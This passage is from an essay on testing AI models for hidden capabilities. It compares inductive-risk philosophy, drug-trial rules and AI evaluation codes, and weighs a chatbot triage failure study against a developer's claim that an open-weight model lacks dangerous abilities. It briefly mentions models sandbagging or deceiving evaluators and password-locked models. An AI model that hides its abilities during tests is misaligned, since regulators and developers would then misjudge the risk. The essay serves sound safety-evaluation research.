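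The rules conflict less than they seem to because they cover different decisions. Matching determines what kind of effort testers need to make, and the harm a mistake could do determines how sure they need to be. Disclosure and controls let other people judge how confident they can be in the result. When the claim covers every possible user, or the model acting alone, matching requires roughly maximum effort.

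### Whether a missed danger justifies a different standard

Many people would reject a symmetric standard because one kind of mistake can do much more harm than the other. A company loses some money if it wrongly concludes that a model can't review code, but a developer that wrongly concludes that a model can't help build a weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths. On this argument, a modest test is enough for a study of AI failure but not for a claim that a model can't do something dangerous.

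Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner's 1953 essay *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* makes the classic argument that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept one have judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

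Rudner's point applies to decisions about AI, but it does not follow that the same failed test shows different things in the two cases. How likely the model is to have the ability after failing the test is a separate question from how unlikely the ability has to be before someone acts.

Suppose that releasing a model with a dangerous ability would cause a loss of D, and that withholding a model without it would cause a loss of W. Releasing has the lower expected loss only if the probability that the model has the ability is below W/(W+D). If D is 99 times W, that probability has to be below 1 percent. A company deciding whether to buy a tool might lose about as much by buying one that fails as by passing up one that works. In that case, it should buy only if the tool is more than 50 percent likely to work.

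Suppose each model fails a test with s = 0.9, and each decision-maker initially put the probability of the ability at 50 percent. By the earlier formula, both should now put it at 9 percent, which is low enough for the company to decide against buying but too high for the developer to release. To get from 50 percent to 1 percent, the developer would need a test with s of about 0.99. The developer's higher stakes justify demanding more elicitation, but both decision-makers should still assign the ability the same probability after this result.

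An ability can also be useful and still be dangerous to overestimate. Wrongly believing that a chatbot can do emergency triage, for example, may kill someone. Dismissing a genuine failure is the worse mistake in that case, so even fairly weak evidence of failure may justify a warning to users. With weapons, the worse mistake is to trust a failure that better elicitation would have reversed.

### Judgments that come before the probability

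This separation depends on an idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in a 1956 reply to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure. Similarly, anyone who reports that s is 0.9 has decided that the checks behind the number were good enough.

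Heather Douglas took the problem further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether slides of liver tissue showed tumours, and experts disagreed about some of them. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous than leaving them out does. The consequences of a mistake can therefore matter before anyone has calculated a probability.

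When a model gives up after a tool returns garbled text, testers must similarly decide whether the tool or the model was at fault. METR deliberately leans towards higher scores, which suits a test for danger. Its guidelines let testers exclude or repeat runs at their discretion, but a much lower score afterwards counts as a sign that someone has manipulated the evaluation.

Separating evidence from decisions therefore answers most of the argument against symmetry. Testers can address much of the rest by reporting doubtful cases separately. Suppose a model clearly succeeds in 10 of 100 runs, clearly fails in 60, and gives doubtful results in the other 30. The success rate is then between 10 and 40 percent, depending on how many of the doubtful runs count as successes. A cautious buyer can assume 10 percent and a cautious safety team can assume 40 percent, using the same record.

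Douglas also separates two ways values can influence a scientist. They may properly affect how much evidence the scientist requires, but they should not serve as a reason to believe or disbelieve the hypothesis. For example, the harm biological weapons could cause is a good reason to test a model for longer, but it is not evidence that the model can help make them.

### Who bears the burden of proof

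When the evidence is inconclusive and someone has to act anyway, the burden of proof determines which side loses. Barnett and Thiergart place that burden on developers, who would have to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Regulation could halt development if the justifications were inadequate.

This would be a heavy burden, because Barnett and Thiergart also think nobody currently knows how to justify assuming full elicitation for models acting on their own. People who consider that risk small will see the proposal as effectively a ban.

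The developer should bear the burden of proof for claims of usefulness too. A company that wants hospitals to rely on its chatbot has to show that the chatbot works, and showing that a critic used a poor prompt doesn't prove that. In both cases, the burden falls on the party asking others to rely on the model. A critic who wants a hospital to abandon a tool that has already helped its patients would also bear a burden.

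### How drug regulators treat a finding of no difference

Drug regulators have long had to interpret trials that find no difference between two treatments. If a company wants to show that its new pill works about as well as an old one, such a result may mean that both pills worked, or that neither did because the patients skipped doses or would have recovered anyway.

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the American drug regulator's edition of an international guideline known as ICH E10. It uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A company that relies on a finding of similarity needs two kinds of evidence for it:

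- Earlier trials of similar design regularly detected the effect of the old drug or of similar ones.
- The company ran the new trial well enough to preserve that ability.

The company also has to set a margin beforehand, the largest shortfall it will try to rule out, and it succeeds only if the confidence interval excludes a shortfall that large. For some conditions, such as depression, even effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in good trials, so finding that the new drug performs similarly to the old one may provide no evidence about whether the new drug works. One remedy is to include both the old drug and a placebo in the trial, so the old drug serves as a positive control.

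The guideline also points out that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to avoid mistakes than researchers who hope to find one, because many mistakes would hide a difference. An AI developer can be in both positions. A broken tool lowers the model's score, which is unwelcome when the developer is testing a product for customers but reassuring when it is testing whether the model could help someone build weapons. A critic who hopes a model will fail also has little reason to fix the tool.

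A margin would stop testers from benefiting from small samples. If a developer declares that a 5 percent success rate would be dangerous, ten failures in a row can't support a claim that the model is unable to do the task, because its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. The developer would need 59 failures in a row. By the same standard, Active Site's biology trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

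But 59 failures with a bad prompt would also satisfy the margin, so testers also need evidence that the elicitation method works. Under ICH E10, evidence from past trials counts only for new trials of similar design. An elicitation method that worked on last year's models may not work on this year's, so AI testers would have to renew that evidence often.

The FDA does not treat the ICH E10 guideline as binding and accepts other approaches that satisfy the law. The European Medicines Agency lists it as currently in effect on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

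### The European Union's code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the most detailed elicitation requirements that AI companies have been asked to accept. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, and this part of the code concerns models that could cause harm on a large scale. Appendix 3.2 combines maximum effort with matching. Companies that sign must use techniques that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, to minimise both underelicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. They must at least match two things:

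- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study
- the context in which they expect people to use the model, including similar scaffolds and tools

Appendix 3.4 requires that testers get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also have enough computing power to repeat tests and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could artificially lower scores. The code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. It also requires qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one whose risks the company has already shown to be acceptable, or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluators.

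The matching requirement is hard to check because the code doesn't specify how capable the misusers are. Its security definitions are much more precise, describing an outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A similar profile for elicitation would let an outside evaluator judge whether a company had matched it.

Companies can also choose not to sign the code and show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Signatories publish only summaries of their reports, only where necessary, and may remove sensitive material. Outsiders can still do some checking, as the Future of Life Institute did when it compared what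 eight companies reported against Appendix 3.2.

The code imposes no duties on people who publish failure studies. A company could follow Appendix 3.2 when testing for weapons risks and still dismiss a study of its health chatbot without offering evidence.

### Protocols for evaluators and medical researchers

The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. They must establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the elicitation. They must also fix egregious failures, provide suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help, which is close to maximum effort on prompting. They record their failed attempts mainly for colleagues, so the protocol doesn't guarantee that outsiders will learn what the institute tried.

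The International Network draws on this protocol and gives more detail. Evaluators should record every change they make, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also divide the test questions into three separate sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70 to 80 percent | Choosing prompts and settings |
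| Evaluation | 20 to 30 percent | Producing the final score, once tuning is over |

The division keeps evaluators from choosing a prompt by its score on the final questions, but it also makes the final result less certain. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the evaluators keep 25 for the final score, a model that fails all 25 could still plausibly have a success rate of up to about 11 percent. If it failed all 100, that limit would be 3 percent. The Network calls its percentages for the division a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more.

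The Network also considers preregistration best practice. Evaluators plan and approve their experiments, and draft the report, before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to stop when the score suits them. But the document covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out red-teaming, trials with human users, most questions about agents, and how to interpret the results, so it does not cover much of the evidence in safety cases and failure studies.

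American guidance is still developing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until February 22 on a draft about measuring uplift, a subject the Network left out.

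Medical researchers have concentrated on disclosure. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), published in 2025, is a checklist of 12 items and 39 sub-items for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under CHART, researchers should identify the exact model, explain how they developed their prompts, describe how and when they queried the chatbot, and define what counted as good performance. TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, covers a wider range of medical studies of language models in 19 items and 50 sub-items. Its items include how researchers designed and selected their prompts and which data they used to do so. Neither guideline sets a minimum level of elicitation, so researchers who tried a single prompt could comply with both.

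### The same questions for a failure study and an inability claim

Five questions cover most of what these rules require. The table applies them to the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health and to OpenAI's claim that its open-weight model gpt-oss fell below the company's High threshold for biological and cyber danger.

| Question | Mount Sinai triage study | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
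| Whose effort did the test represent? | Nobody's exactly, since patients rarely write such prompts | A well-equipped attacker's |
| How much effort was there? | One prompt and one answer, with no follow-up questions | Reinforcement learning on related tasks, with a web browser or coding tools |
| What did the testers fix in advance? | They kept one prompt throughout but added four emergencies during peer review | OpenAI had defined the High category but not the score that would reach it |
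| Would the test have detected success? | Yes in textbook emergencies, but less clearly in cases that develop over hours | Yes up to the level of o3, which scored higher, but only if the training brought the ability out |
| What would more effort add? | Unknown for ChatGPT Health; free-text answers helped some models and hurt others | Unknown; outsiders can keep improving the model for years |

OpenAI made far more effort and used more suitable methods. The Mount Sinai group had a more direct positive control, because the same chatbot passed under the same restrictions, though on easier cases. o3's scores show that the tests could detect more ability than gpt-oss displayed, but not that the fine-tuning would have recovered an ability that gpt-oss had but did not display. OpenAI could check this by applying the same training to a password-locked copy.

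Each test supports a narrow conclusion. ChatGPT Health gave bad advice in certain cases when asked in a certain way, and a skilled team could not make gpt-oss as capable as o3 with the methods of mid-2025. Readers who reject the first conclusion because someone might have found a better format should also accept that someone might find a better way to train gpt-oss.

Not knowing how much more effort would change the results still matters more for the decision about gpt-oss. OpenAI can change ChatGPT Health when new evidence appears, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Readers should judge both tests by the same questions, but how much doubt OpenAI should tolerate in each case depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

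### What someone who raises the objection owes

Critics can raise underelicitation against any failed test, so they should at least name the missing effort and explain why it matters for the claim. "They should have prompted it better" gives the reader almost nothing to assess, but "the model could not run the programs" is specific and should lower the reader's estimate of s, even if the critic has done no experiment.

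A rerun is much stronger support, especially if it changes one thing at a time. One example is the rerun of Meta's hacking tests that raised one score from 5 to 100 percent. Barnett and Thiergart report that the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 71 percent on its first attempt in a new scaffold, so most of the gain came from the scaffold rather than extra tries.

Critics who rerun a test should disclose the same things as the original testers, including how many set-ups they tried. They should also rerun some of the tasks the model succeeded on, as Davis and Marcus did with GPT-3.

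Who should do the rerun depends on who has access. OpenAI could have tested ChatGPT Health in realistic conversations when it criticised the Mount Sinai study, so it owed readers more than a statement. An outsider who doubts a developer's claim that a model lacks a capability often can't fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards, so they can reasonably offer a prediction instead. The developer should then either test the prediction or give someone else the access to do so.

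A useful prediction specifies what help the model will get and what result it will achieve. In the example at the beginning, a model found four of fifty security flaws, and a critic thought it might find forty with more help. The critic could predict that the model will find at least 25 if it can run the programs and try each one twenty times. Suppose the critic is 90 percent sure that the model has the ability, and thinks this set-up would reveal the ability, if it exists, four times in five. If the model finds only six flaws, the critic's confidence should fall to about 64 percent. If the model also falls short in a second set-up that is equally likely to reveal the ability and has independent weaknesses, the critic's confidence should fall to about 26 percent.

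The original testers can make a commitment too. METR's declaration that no easy improvement is known is in effect a prediction that critics will not find one. METR recommends that, ideally, a second team try to beat the score and that someone later compare the model's actual performance with the testers' forecast.
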